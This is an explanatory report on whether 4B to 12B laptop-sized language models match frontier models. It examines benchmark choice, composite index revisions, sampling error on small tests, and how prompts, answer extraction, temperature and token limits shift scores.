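# Do small language models match frontier models? Why benchmark scores are hard to compare

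## What is being compared

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The numbers it uses to compute these probabilities are its parameters. Developers set them by training the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters a little at a time until its predictions are good. Models range from under a billion parameters to more than a trillion. In this report, a small model has about 4 to 12 billion parameters (written 4B to 12B), which is about what an ordinary laptop can hold. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available to the public at a stated date.

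Developers and commentators often say that small models now match the frontier models of a year or two ago. Their evidence is nearly always a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them.

### Parameters, total and active

Memory determines which models a laptop can run. Developers commonly publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 9 billion parameters (9B) takes up 18 gigabytes. Quantization, or storing the parameters at lower precision, reduces this. At four bits per parameter, the same model takes up 4.5 gigabytes plus working space. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other firms' models under the same conditions, gives practical figures of roughly 6 gigabytes for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B and 3 gigabytes for the 4B version (*Qwen3.5 small models*, 2026).

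An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters to produce each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token, so the active parameter count is much lower than the total. Google DeepMind lists 25.2B total and 3.8B active parameters for its Gemma 4 26B A4B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts at a time plus one shared expert. Speed depends mostly on the active count, and Google DeepMind advertises the model as almost as fast as a 4B one. Memory depends on the total count. Despite the "A4B" in its name, the model is not small in the sense used here, because a laptop running it still has to store all 25.2B parameters.

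Even dense models can have two sizes, because some developers don't count the embeddings, the lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers. Gemma 4 E4B has 4.5B "effective" parameters and 8B with embeddings. K2 Horizon 7B stores 9B, according to vLLM's *K2 Horizon 7B*, a guide to running the model. Both are under 12B on either count.

### Open weights and distillation

Small models usually come with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few developers release that much. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Open weights let outsiders re-run a benchmark on the exact model the developer tested, but outsiders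 need the training data to check whether it contains the test questions.

Distillation is one reason small models have improved so fast. A developer has a large model answer many questions, often with its working written out, and trains a smaller model to reproduce the answers. The small model learns much of the large model's way of solving problems without going through the same training. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it published 7B and 8B models trained on the output of its far larger R1. Distillation makes it slightly odd to compare a small model with an earlier frontier model, since the small model may have been trained on that model's output.

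### Reasoning mode

Many current models can either answer immediately or write out their working first, often thousands of tokens of it. Writing out the working first is called reasoning mode. In Gemma 4, a single marker at the start of the instructions turns it on.

Reasoning mode changes scores a good deal. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored 39 on a composite index with reasoning and 32 without in April 2026, using 39 million tokens with reasoning and 7.1 million without. Small models can use many more tokens than frontier models. Qwen3.5 9B generated about 260 million tokens on the same tests, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then a frontier model, generated 57 million.

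Frontier models have effort settings too, and their scores can vary widely with the setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its October index with low effort and at 58 with maximum effort. So a model's name alone does not identify what somebody tested.

### The models, as of early December 2026

K2 Horizon 7B is the strongest small model on Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, with 263 points on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing old models with new ones. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, launched the K2 Horizon family on 3 September 2026 and released the training data and code along with the weights (MBZUAI, 2026). Alibaba released Qwen3.5 9B and 4B around the start of March 2026. Google launched Gemma 4, including E4B, on 2 April (The Next Web, 2026) and added the 12B version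 later. Older small models such as Falcon-H1R-7B, Ministral 3 8B and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 still appear in comparison tables.

Much of the excitement about "laptop" models concerns models that are not especially small. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the model "truly astonishing" for equalling OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It has 27 billion parameters and runs on a well-equipped laptop after quantization. But it scores 303 on the Progress Index, 40 points above K2 Horizon 7B, and its results are not evidence of what models a third of its size can do.

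*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the frontier models on the same scale with 368 on 3 December 2026. Artificial Analysis announced on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had entered its other composite, the Intelligence Index, in second place. Google's best model in the October edition of that index was Gemini 4 Argon, and Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November.

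### The tests

Four of the tests that matter most here consist of questions with one correct answer. The descriptions come from Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*.

MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions across 14 subjects, from law to physics, with ten options each, so blind guessing earns about 10%. GPQA Diamond has 198 hard science questions. People with doctorates in the field get 65% of them right, and skilled people from outside it get 34% even with web access. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%, which makes middling scores look better than they are. A model that can work out half the answers and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average.

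AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. Its two papers each year have 30 problems in total, and every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so a guess is almost never right. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that experts wrote and vetted, and it is meant to be about as hard as an exam with fixed answers can get. A refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, appeared in 2026.

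Terminal-Bench tests a model as an agent. The model types commands into a computer over many steps to finish a job in software, science or security, and a program then checks the result. The version matters because 2.1 has 89 tasks and 4.0 has 66 harder ones.

The current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis often changes which tests it includes. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond on 4 September. HLE-Diamond replaced Humanity's Last Exam in October. Google DeepMind's results table for Gemma 4 still includes scores on all four of the older tests or their yearly successors, as developers of small models generally do. Most claims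 about small models therefore rely on tests that a leading independent tester no longer uses to rank frontier models.

Changing the benchmarks that make up the index also shifts every score. Qwen3.5 35B A3B scored 37 on the index in April 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 12B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* lists it at 30 under version 4.1.1, although Alibaba had not changed the model. A score from March and a score from October are therefore results on different sets of tests.

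Artificial Analysis made these replacements for two reasons. The first is saturation, when strong models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. This was the stated reason for dropping GPQA Diamond. (A test can also have a floor, where weak models all score near zero or near chance. Gemma 4 12B gets 5.2% on Humanity's Last Exam.) The second is contamination, when a model's training data contains test questions, answers or close variants. Anyone can download the MMLU-Pro questions, and old AIME papers are all over the web, so a model may have been trained on them. The usual defence is to keep the questions or answers private, and tests that do this now carry 60% of the index's weight.

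### Three meanings of "match"

The narrowest claim is that two models get the same score on one test. This is the easiest claim to check, but readers can easily infer too much from it. Gemma 4 12B scores 78.8% on GPQA Diamond, well above the 65% of the human experts, but few chemists would conclude that it could do their job. Developers often widen the claim by counting the tests on which their model does well. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* reports that in Alibaba's own trials, Qwen3.5 9B beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model more than ten times its size, on most language tests but not on those for reasoning and coding. This is still a list of single-test results, and the losses are in areas many users care about. gpt-oss-120B was also not a frontier model. OpenAI released it as an open-weight model in August 2025, the same month as the stronger GPT-5.

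A second claim is that two models have the same composite score. This is harder to achieve by luck or by training for one exam, but models with the same average can differ widely on its parts. On the current Intelligence Index, factual accuracy carries 10% of the weight and a set of scientific tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench carries 15%. A model that trails by 30 points on factual accuracy loses 3 index points, which it can make up by scoring 20 points higher on the scientific tasks. Something similar happened in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis announced that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium effort, both with 42. Qwen led 55 to 46 on the tests of agent work, but scored −42 against GPT-5's −10 on a test of factual recall that deducts marks for wrong answers.

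Most people take "match" to mean a third claim, that one model would do a person's actual work as well as the other. Benchmarks support this claim only indirectly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although by Raschka's count R1 was only 130 days behind the frontier when it came out. "No one" cannot be literally true, but a model can clearly do well on leaderboards and still be little used. Some newer tests are closer to real work. FrontierCode 2.0, for instance, gives credit for a code change only if the software's maintainer would accept it.

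The first claim can hold while the third fails, as an invented example shows. Suppose a 9B model and a frontier model each answer 158 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly, or 80%, on a fair test with no contamination. An accountant then asks each model to reconcile a month of supplier invoices with the bank records. The job takes 40 steps, and one wrong step spoils the result. Say the small model gets each step right 97% of the time and the frontier model 99.7%. If the errors are independent and neither model catches its own, the small model completes 0.97⁴⁰ of the months correctly, about 30%, and the frontier model 0.997⁴⁰, about 89%. The accountant cannot tell which of the small model's months are wrong without redoing them, so it saves her very little work. GPQA misses this difference because each question is scored separately, so an error on one does not spoil the others. A small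 model that checked its own work would do better, but a GPQA score does not show whether it does.

All three claims also need a date for the frontier. Against today's frontier, the composite claim is false for small models: K2 Horizon 7B has 263 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 368. Against an earlier frontier, it may be true. The lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a smaller or open model reaching it. Raschka counts it in days for the largest open models. "A year or two ago" is a loose way to state a lag. The leaders in early January 2026 were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the top three in The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*. The leaders in December 2024 included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker. A small model might match the December 2024 leaders and still fall well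 short of the January 2026 ones.

How close a small model comes to the frontier depends heavily on the date of the frontier models it is compared with. The headline of the April announcement used the phrase "GPT-5 level intelligence", but GPT-5 was then eight months old and running at medium effort. The best models that month scored 57, which was 15 points more than Qwen3.5 27B. Someone choosing a model to use today needs a comparison with today's frontier, while a comparison with an earlier frontier indicates how long an ability is available only on a few companies' servers before it can run on a laptop.

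## Published scores and league tables

Taken at face value, the published tables make a good case for a match. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models of that name, lists Qwen3.5 9B at 81.7% on GPQA Diamond. It lists the far larger gpt-oss-120B at 80.1%. The model card compares the two on 22 language tests, and the small model leads on 14. These are some of them, in per cent:

| Test | What it covers | Qwen3.5 9B | gpt-oss-120B |
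|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | hard science questions | 81.7 | 80.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in 14 subjects | 82.5 | 80.8 |
| C-Eval | exam questions in Chinese | 88.2 | 76.2 |
| AA-LCR | questions about long documents | 63.0 | 50.7 |
| IFBench | following instructions | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | contest mathematics | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | programming | 65.6 | 82.7 |
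| OJBench | programming | 29.2 | 41.5 |

Qwen3.5 9B leads gpt-oss-120B on all five tests of knowledge and science and on both tests with long documents. It trails on all four tests of mathematics and programming, by 17 points on LiveCodeBench. The model card also includes four tests of agent work but gives no gpt-oss-120B scores for them. Alibaba chose both the tests and the rival models in its table, so Qwen's lead on 14 of 22 tests partly reflects those choices. If the table had included six more programming tests, Qwen would probably have led on 14 of 28.

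Figures from outside Alibaba also show Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-120B nearly tied. On the model-comparison site LLMBase, *gpt-oss-120b (high) vs. Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* lists gpt-oss-120B at 78.2% on GPQA Diamond, and *Model Comparison* lists Qwen3.5 9B at 80.6%. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis put Qwen3.5 9B at 32 in March 2026, and LLMBase lists gpt-oss-120B at 33.3. These two scores seem to come from the same version of the index, since both sources give Qwen3.5 4B a 27.

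### Six to twelve months on one graphics card

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared many models and found that the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card match the scores of frontier models after 6 to 12 months. Its reference card was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The data end in August 2025, with GPT-5.

Epoch first worked out the largest model that each card could hold. It added the memory for the weights at 0.54 bytes (about four bits) per parameter, 6.6 GiB of working memory for a context of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB of overhead (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB). The older RTX 4090 has about 22.4 GiB. A 27B model needs 13.6 GiB for its weights and 22.2 GiB in all, so it just fits. The same calculation gives about 40B for the 5090.

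It then collected scores for the strongest open models under the limit, using Artificial Analysis' results where they existed and its own where they did not. It used developers' figures only as a last resort, because they tend to be slightly high. It fitted one straight line to these models' best scores by release date and another to the frontier's, then measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 6.3 on the Intelligence Index. On LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months.

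Qwen3.5 9B fits this pattern, though it is far below the size limit. It scored 81.7% on GPQA Diamond in early March 2026. The first frontier model in the table to pass that score was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84% in March 2025, a little over eleven months earlier. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a laptop model can match frontier models from a year earlier.

Frontier models have little room left to improve on GPQA Diamond. LLMBase compares Qwen3.5 9B with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a frontier model from April 2026, at its xhigh effort setting. The small model trails by 13 points on GPQA Diamond (80.6 against 93.5), 31 on Humanity's Last Exam (13.3 against 44.3) and 36 on Terminal-Bench Hard (24.2 against 60.6). Even on GPQA Diamond, it gets about three times as many questions wrong.

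### What a short lag would mean for policy

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the lag that a company cannot hold a market for long with a fixed level of capability. It also concludes that regulators have fewer options, because whatever appears at the frontier will probably be available to everyone, without restrictions, in less than a year. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse customers, watch for misuse or switch the model off, but it cannot do these things once people have downloaded the weights. On this argument, a rule that binds only the companies at the frontier delays the spread of a dangerous capability by some months but does not prevent it.

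The argument covers "any capabilities appearing at the frontier", which is broader than the evidence. The lags come from two exams, a users' vote and a composite index that included no agent tests in August 2025. If small models catch up on exams sooner than on long practical tasks, regulators have longer than 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks, so the real-world lag "may be somewhat longer".

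Epoch's size limit rose from 28B to 40B when the RTX 5090 came out, so some of the progress comes from better graphics cards rather than better models of a given size. The best GPQA Diamond score in the table for a model under 12B is 62.6%, from LG's EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, compared with 74% for a 32B model under the full limit. The limit is also generous for reasoning mode. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would raise the working memory to 15 GiB. By the same calculation, that leaves room for only about 11B parameters on the RTX 4090 and 25B on the 5090, unless the user compresses the working memory.

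The averages also don't show how the lag changes over time. On LM Arena, the open models gained 125 rating points a year and the frontier gained 80. At the frontier's rate, a lag of 12.4 months corresponds to a gap of about 83 points. If the open models kept gaining 45 points a year on the frontier, they would close that gap in under two years, though these rates can't be expected to hold that long. While the gap is closing, a single average understates the lag at the start of the period and overstates it at the end.

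The GPQA scores also come from different testers. Most of the open models' scores are from Artificial Analysis, and all of the frontier models' scores are Epoch's own. In the table, the frontier rises from 31% (GPT-4, June 2023) to 85% (GPT-5, August 2025), or about 2 points a month, so a consistent 5-point difference between the testers would shift the lag by about two and a half months. Differences can be this large. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B has a GPQA Diamond score of 62% in the table and 71.5% on Qwen's card, a gap equal to about four and a half months of frontier progress.

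### How much of a lead is chance

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so luck alone can move a score by several points. Suppose the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and a model can answer a fraction p of the pool. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average value of one answer is p, and its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p).

For n independent questions the variances add up to np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a model's score and its true p:

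SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of Qwen3.5 9B's score is √(0.817 × 0.183/198) = 0.027, or 2.7 points. For gpt-oss-120B it is 2.8 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.7² + 2.8²), or about 3.9 points. Qwen3.5 9B's lead of 1.6 points is about 0.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than two-thirds of the time.

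The same arithmetic weakens the claim that the two models match. Qwen3.5 9B leads gpt-oss-120B by 1.6 points, and two standard errors either side of that lead run from about 6 points behind to 9 points ahead. A test of 198 questions would often give a result like this one even if Qwen3.5 9B were clearly worse, or clearly better, at this kind of question.

Treating the two scores as independent is a simplification, because both models answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question would usually give a smaller standard error, but this lead would still be too small to distinguish from chance. A difference of 1.6 points is about three questions. Even in the most favourable case, where the models agree on all the others and the three disagreements all go the same way, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in four, as often as three tosses of a fair coin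 land the same way.

Neither 81.7% nor 80.1% of 198 is a whole number of questions, so both scores are presumably averages over several runs. Averaging reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from which questions the test happens to contain. Suppose a model always gets 60% of the questions right and gets each of the others right half the time, so its average score is 80%. Its variance per question is 0.16, of which 0.10 comes from variation between runs and 0.06 from the mix of questions. The standard error is 2.8 points for one run and √((0.10/5 + 0.06)/198), or 2.0 points, for five runs, and no number of runs gets it below 1.7.

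More questions reduce this uncertainty. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3.5 9B leads by 1.7 points, almost the same margin, but the test has 12,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference is only 0.5 points. The lead is more than three standard errors, and chance is a poor explanation for it. The 17-point deficit on LiveCodeBench would be nearly three standard errors even on a test of 100 questions. The card therefore gives reasonably firm evidence that the small model is slightly ahead on one large exam and well behind on programming. Its evidence is weakest for the more striking result, a tie on expert science.

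A standard error covers only this kind of luck. It would be just as small if the model had seen the MMLU-Pro questions in training or if the tester had prompted it badly.

### Reading across a row

A single lucky test matters less when a small model matches on several. Epoch AI's table has an example in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8B model that DeepSeek made in May 2025 by distilling its much larger R1-0528. These rows come from the table, with index scores on the version then in use:

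| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 61 | 74 | 42 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 60 | 74 | 43 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 83 | 85 | 67 |
| Hunyuan-4B | August 2025 | 61.1 | 51.9 | no score |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | May 2024 | 49 | 74 | 30 |

The 8B model matches OpenAI's o1-mini, released eight and a half months earlier, on all three measures. This is a better match than the Qwen one, but the three measures are not independent. The index's eight tests included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so two models that match on those exams already match on a quarter of the index's tests.

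o1-mini was also the cut-down member of OpenAI's first series of reasoning models. The full o1 arrived in December 2024 and has 75, 84 and 52 in the same table. By the time the 8B model came out, o3 was 22 points ahead of it on GPQA Diamond. Nor did distillation carry over everything the larger model could do. Willison (2025) quotes Artificial Analysis' index score for R1-0528 in August 2025, which was 59. The 8B model trained on its output has 42.

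Tencent's Hunyuan-4B has much stranger results, beating GPT-4o by 12 points on GPQA Diamond but losing to it by 22 on MMLU-Pro. By the formula above, the GPQA lead is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. A reader might conclude that the model reasons about science better than GPT-4o but knows far less, which is plausible for a small model.

The row mixes scores from two models. Tencent (2025) publishes one table for the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and another for the Instruct version, which was trained further to act as an assistant. The 51.91 on MMLU-Pro belongs to the base model, which scored 43.52 on GPQA. The 61.1 on GPQA Diamond belongs to the Instruct model, which writes out its working by default and has no MMLU-Pro score in Tencent's tables. The base model is behind GPT-4o on both exams, and these figures don't show how the Instruct model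 would do on MMLU-Pro. The row for Hunyuan-7B also mixes the two versions, with 57.79 from the base model and 60.1 from the Instruct model.

The rest of the table shows some sign of this. Models that score 60 to 62 on GPQA Diamond usually score 74 to 78 on MMLU-Pro, as o1-mini, the 8B DeepSeek model, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 14B do. A model that scores 61 and 52 is far outside that pattern. Xiaomi's 7.8B MiMo, at 60.6 and 58.6, is also outside it and is worth checking against its developer's own tables.

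The mistake probably does not affect the estimate of 6 to 12 months, because Epoch fitted its lines to the best models at each date and Hunyuan-4B was not one of them. It matters to anyone who looks up a single small model in the table. Laptop users face a further mismatch, because Epoch's size limit assumes weights at about four bits, but 61.1 is Tencent's score at 16 bits. One of Tencent's four-bit versions scored 58.1.

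### Scores from different versions of an index

The Intelligence Index keeps its name when its tests change, so scores from different versions can look comparable when they aren't. Qwen3.5 9B, which runs on a laptop, scored 32 in March 2026. GPT-4o's score of 30 in Epoch AI's table comes from the August 2025 index, so the two scores don't show that Qwen3.5 9B has overtaken GPT-4o. Version 4.0 dropped three of the August 2025 index's eight tests and added harder ones, several of them agent tasks. According to VentureBeat, the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below.

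Here the false comparison is unfair to the small model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (Nov '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives GPT-4o a score of 17 on version 4.0. That score is for the November 2024 release and Epoch's row is for the May release, but the two are close enough to show the direction of the error. On the same tests, Qwen3.5 9B scores almost twice as high as GPT-4o, although it generated nearly a hundred times as many tokens.

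GPT-5 scores 69 in Epoch AI's table, which gives no effort setting, and 42 at medium effort in Artificial Analysis' comparison of April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), published on launch day, lists 68 at high effort, 67 at medium, 64 at low and 44 at minimal. The 69 is therefore almost certainly the high-effort score, later revised by a point. About two points of the apparent 27-point fall come from the effort setting and that revision, and the other 25 come from the change of tests.

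Comparing scores from different versions of the index can make an 8B model appear to match GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 42 on the August 2025 version, and GPT-5 at medium effort scored 42 on the April 2026 version. On the August 2025 version, GPT-5 at medium effort scored 25 points higher than the 8B model.

Subtracting a fixed number from the old scores does not solve the problem. Four models have scores on both versions, or nearly so:

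| Model | August 2025 | Early 2026 | Change | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 67 | 42 | −25 | 63% |
| GPT-5 (low) | 64 | 39 | −25 | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 49 | about 24 | −25 | 49% |
| GPT-4o (two releases) | 30 | 17 | −13 | 57% |

You can't convert every model's old score to its new one by subtracting a fixed number of points or multiplying by a fixed factor. Subtracting 25 works for three of the models but would put GPT-4o at 5. Multiplying by 0.6 works for GPT-5 but would put gpt-oss-20B at 29, five points too high. Models lose different amounts because they differ in how well they did on the dropped tests and how well they do on the new ones.

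Sites that copy index scores without a date can spread the confusion. LLMBase lists Qwen3.5 4B at 27.1 on one page and Qwen3.5 9B at 25.0 on a later page that includes GPT-5.5. Yet the 9B model leads on six of the seven individual tests that both pages list, including Humanity's Last Exam (13.3 against 7.8) and the programming test SciCode (27.5 against 16.1). The 4B model's higher composite score is presumably due to an update of the index between the two pages.

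The scores fell further in the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Qwen3.5 9B* lists Qwen3.5 9B at 11 on version 4.3.2, a third of its March score. The same page lists the model without reasoning at 13, which would mean that it does better without reasoning, but the 13 is an estimate and the 11 is not. The page's summary still uses the 13 as the model's best score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (May '24)* now puts GPT-4o at an estimated 7. The 11 and the 7 are hard to compare, since one is an estimate and they may come from different versions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now retains only one of the eight tests of August 2025, Humanity's Last Exam, as HLE-Diamond.

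Scores from two different sets of tests can be roughly compared through a model that took both. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis found that gpt-oss-120B beat OpenAI's o3-mini and trailed o4-mini and o3, as quoted by Willison. In early 2026, Qwen3.5 9B scored about a point below gpt-oss-120B. That would put the 9B model somewhere near o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, thirteen months before Qwen3.5 9B. The estimate is shaky because Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-120B do well on different tests, even though their totals are similar. According to LLMBase, Qwen3.5 9B scores 86.8% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-support conversations, against 65.8% for gpt-oss-120B, while gpt-oss-120B leads by 11 points on SciCode. An index with more programming and no τ²-Bench would give a different estimate. A more reliable comparison needs many models that have taken both sets of tests.

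## The same model tested under different conditions

Two scores on the same test can differ because the testers ran it differently. The test set-up, or harness, is everything about a test run except the model and the questions. It includes the wording of the prompt, the program that finds the answer in the model's text, and the limit on how much the model may write.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models, from 8B models to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the worst cases, a single choice in the testing setup changed a score by more than 80 points. One benchmark's software stopped each answer at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B produces a line break while still writing out its reasoning, so the software cut it off and recorded a blank. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

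This error affected only one of the ten models and was large enough to notice easily. Smaller errors are harder to spot. Swapping the program that extracts the answer changed the scores of eight models, by a median of 1.3 points, and changing the prompting mode changed all ten, by a median of 7. For comparison, Qwen3.5 9B leads gpt-oss-120B by 1.6 points on GPQA Diamond.

### Prompt wording and worked examples

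The wording of a prompt now barely affects strong models' scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test under three prompts. The first simply asked for the answer, the second told the model to act as an expert tutor and follow a set method, and the third required a single-letter answer. Ku counted differences of up to 2 points as a match, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within that margin in every comparison.

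The two small models, a 7B and an 8B that DeepSeek distilled from R1, never passed this check, although their averages moved by at most 1.5 points. This is mostly because it takes many more questions to show that a middling score has stayed the same. On 1,037 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points for a score of 57% but only 0.3 for a score of 98.8%. On a shorter exam of 77 questions, the 8B model scored 53.2% with the first prompt and 70.1% with the third. On the 1,037 questions, the same prompts gave 63.2% and 62.7%. Someone who ran only the short exam might have concluded that the model needed strict instructions.

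Larger models' scores on short tests are also unstable. When *RCScore* (2025) rephrased instructions as statements, questions, exclamations and commands, the AIME scores of Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B each shifted by 6.7 points, which is two problems on a set of 30.

Worked examples have a much larger effect. Testers often put a few solved questions in the prompt to show the model what an answer should look like. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating these examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the separator, they could rank any of the three models first.

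Large models' scores were no more stable. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". These figures exaggerate the risk in an ordinary comparison because they are the extremes of 30 attempts, and a sensible tester wouldn't use a question mark there. Telling the model which separator to expect helped, adding 14.2 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by using instructions without examples.

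### Extracting the answer

A model can work out the right answer and still score nothing if the scoring program fails to find or recognise it. The method that needs the least computing is pattern matching, in which the model is told to end with a fixed phrase and a program searches for it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern matching on 36 models with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. Pattern matching understated Qwen3 8B's score by 7.0 points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 points on mathematics. About half of the loss in mathematics came from answers the program could not find, and the rest from answers it found but did not recognise as correct, as can happen when one answer is written "2.00" and the other "2$".

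The penalty varies a good deal between models. On multiple choice, Gemma 3 12B lost 0.1 points and Llama 3 8B lost 23.3. The larger model can also lose more. Qwen3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple choice, so pattern matching understated its lead over Qwen3 8B by almost 17 points.

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found the same problem on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of them. The leaderboard counted a mathematical answer only if it came in a set sentence ending "I hope it is correct." A user, ChuckMcSneed, pointed out in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* that the model's mathematics score was suspiciously low, and the maintainers confirmed that correct answers in another format did not count. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when a better program marked all 3,751 models, the average score rose by 4.66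 points, Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a similar dispute in 2023, when the leaderboard's MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models differed from Meta's own.

### Temperature and the token limit

A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature T controls how sharply it favours the best token:

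P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

Suppose some bad token is a hundredth as likely as the best one at T = 1. Dividing the scores by T raises this ratio to the power 1/T, so the bad token is about 1/720 as likely as the best one at T = 0.7 and 1/35 as likely at T = 1.3. In an answer of a thousand tokens, a bad token can be sampled at any of a thousand steps, and one early on can lead to errors in everything after it.

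*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open models of 1.7B to 12B on MMLU-Pro with reasoning mode off. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models, including Qwen3.5 9B, lost 17 to 38 points, and the other seven, including Gemma 4 E4B, lost at most 10. The models lost points because they rambled until they hit the token limit or stopped without answering, not because they gave more wrong answers. Most software uses a temperature between 0.6 and 1.0, and twelve of the thirteen models kept their accuracy in that range, so temperature is mainly a problem for tests run outside the default settings. The evidence is thin, with 50 questions per test, and the MMLU-Pro questions were all about business.

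The token limit cut off many answers even at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa allowed 1,024 tokens per MMLU-Pro answer, and at temperature 0.7, Qwen3.5 9B reached the limit on 29% of its answers and OLMo 3 7B on 47%. An answer cut off partway through a sensible calculation usually gets no credit. In the cybersecurity audit, a tight token limit lowered one model's score by 81 points. Artificial Analysis allows 16,384 tokens for non-reasoning models and the developer's stated maximum for reasoning models.

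### Serving software and tools

The software that runs the model can also change its answers. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three models of 1B to 1.5B parameters through five programs, always taking the most likely token so that chance played no part. Gemma 3 1B scored almost the same in all of them. Llama 3.2 1B's scores on 14 measures differed by an average of 5.5 points between the reference program and Ollama, which many people use to run models at home. Ollama formats prompts differently and converts the weights to another file format, and the experiment could not separate the two causes.

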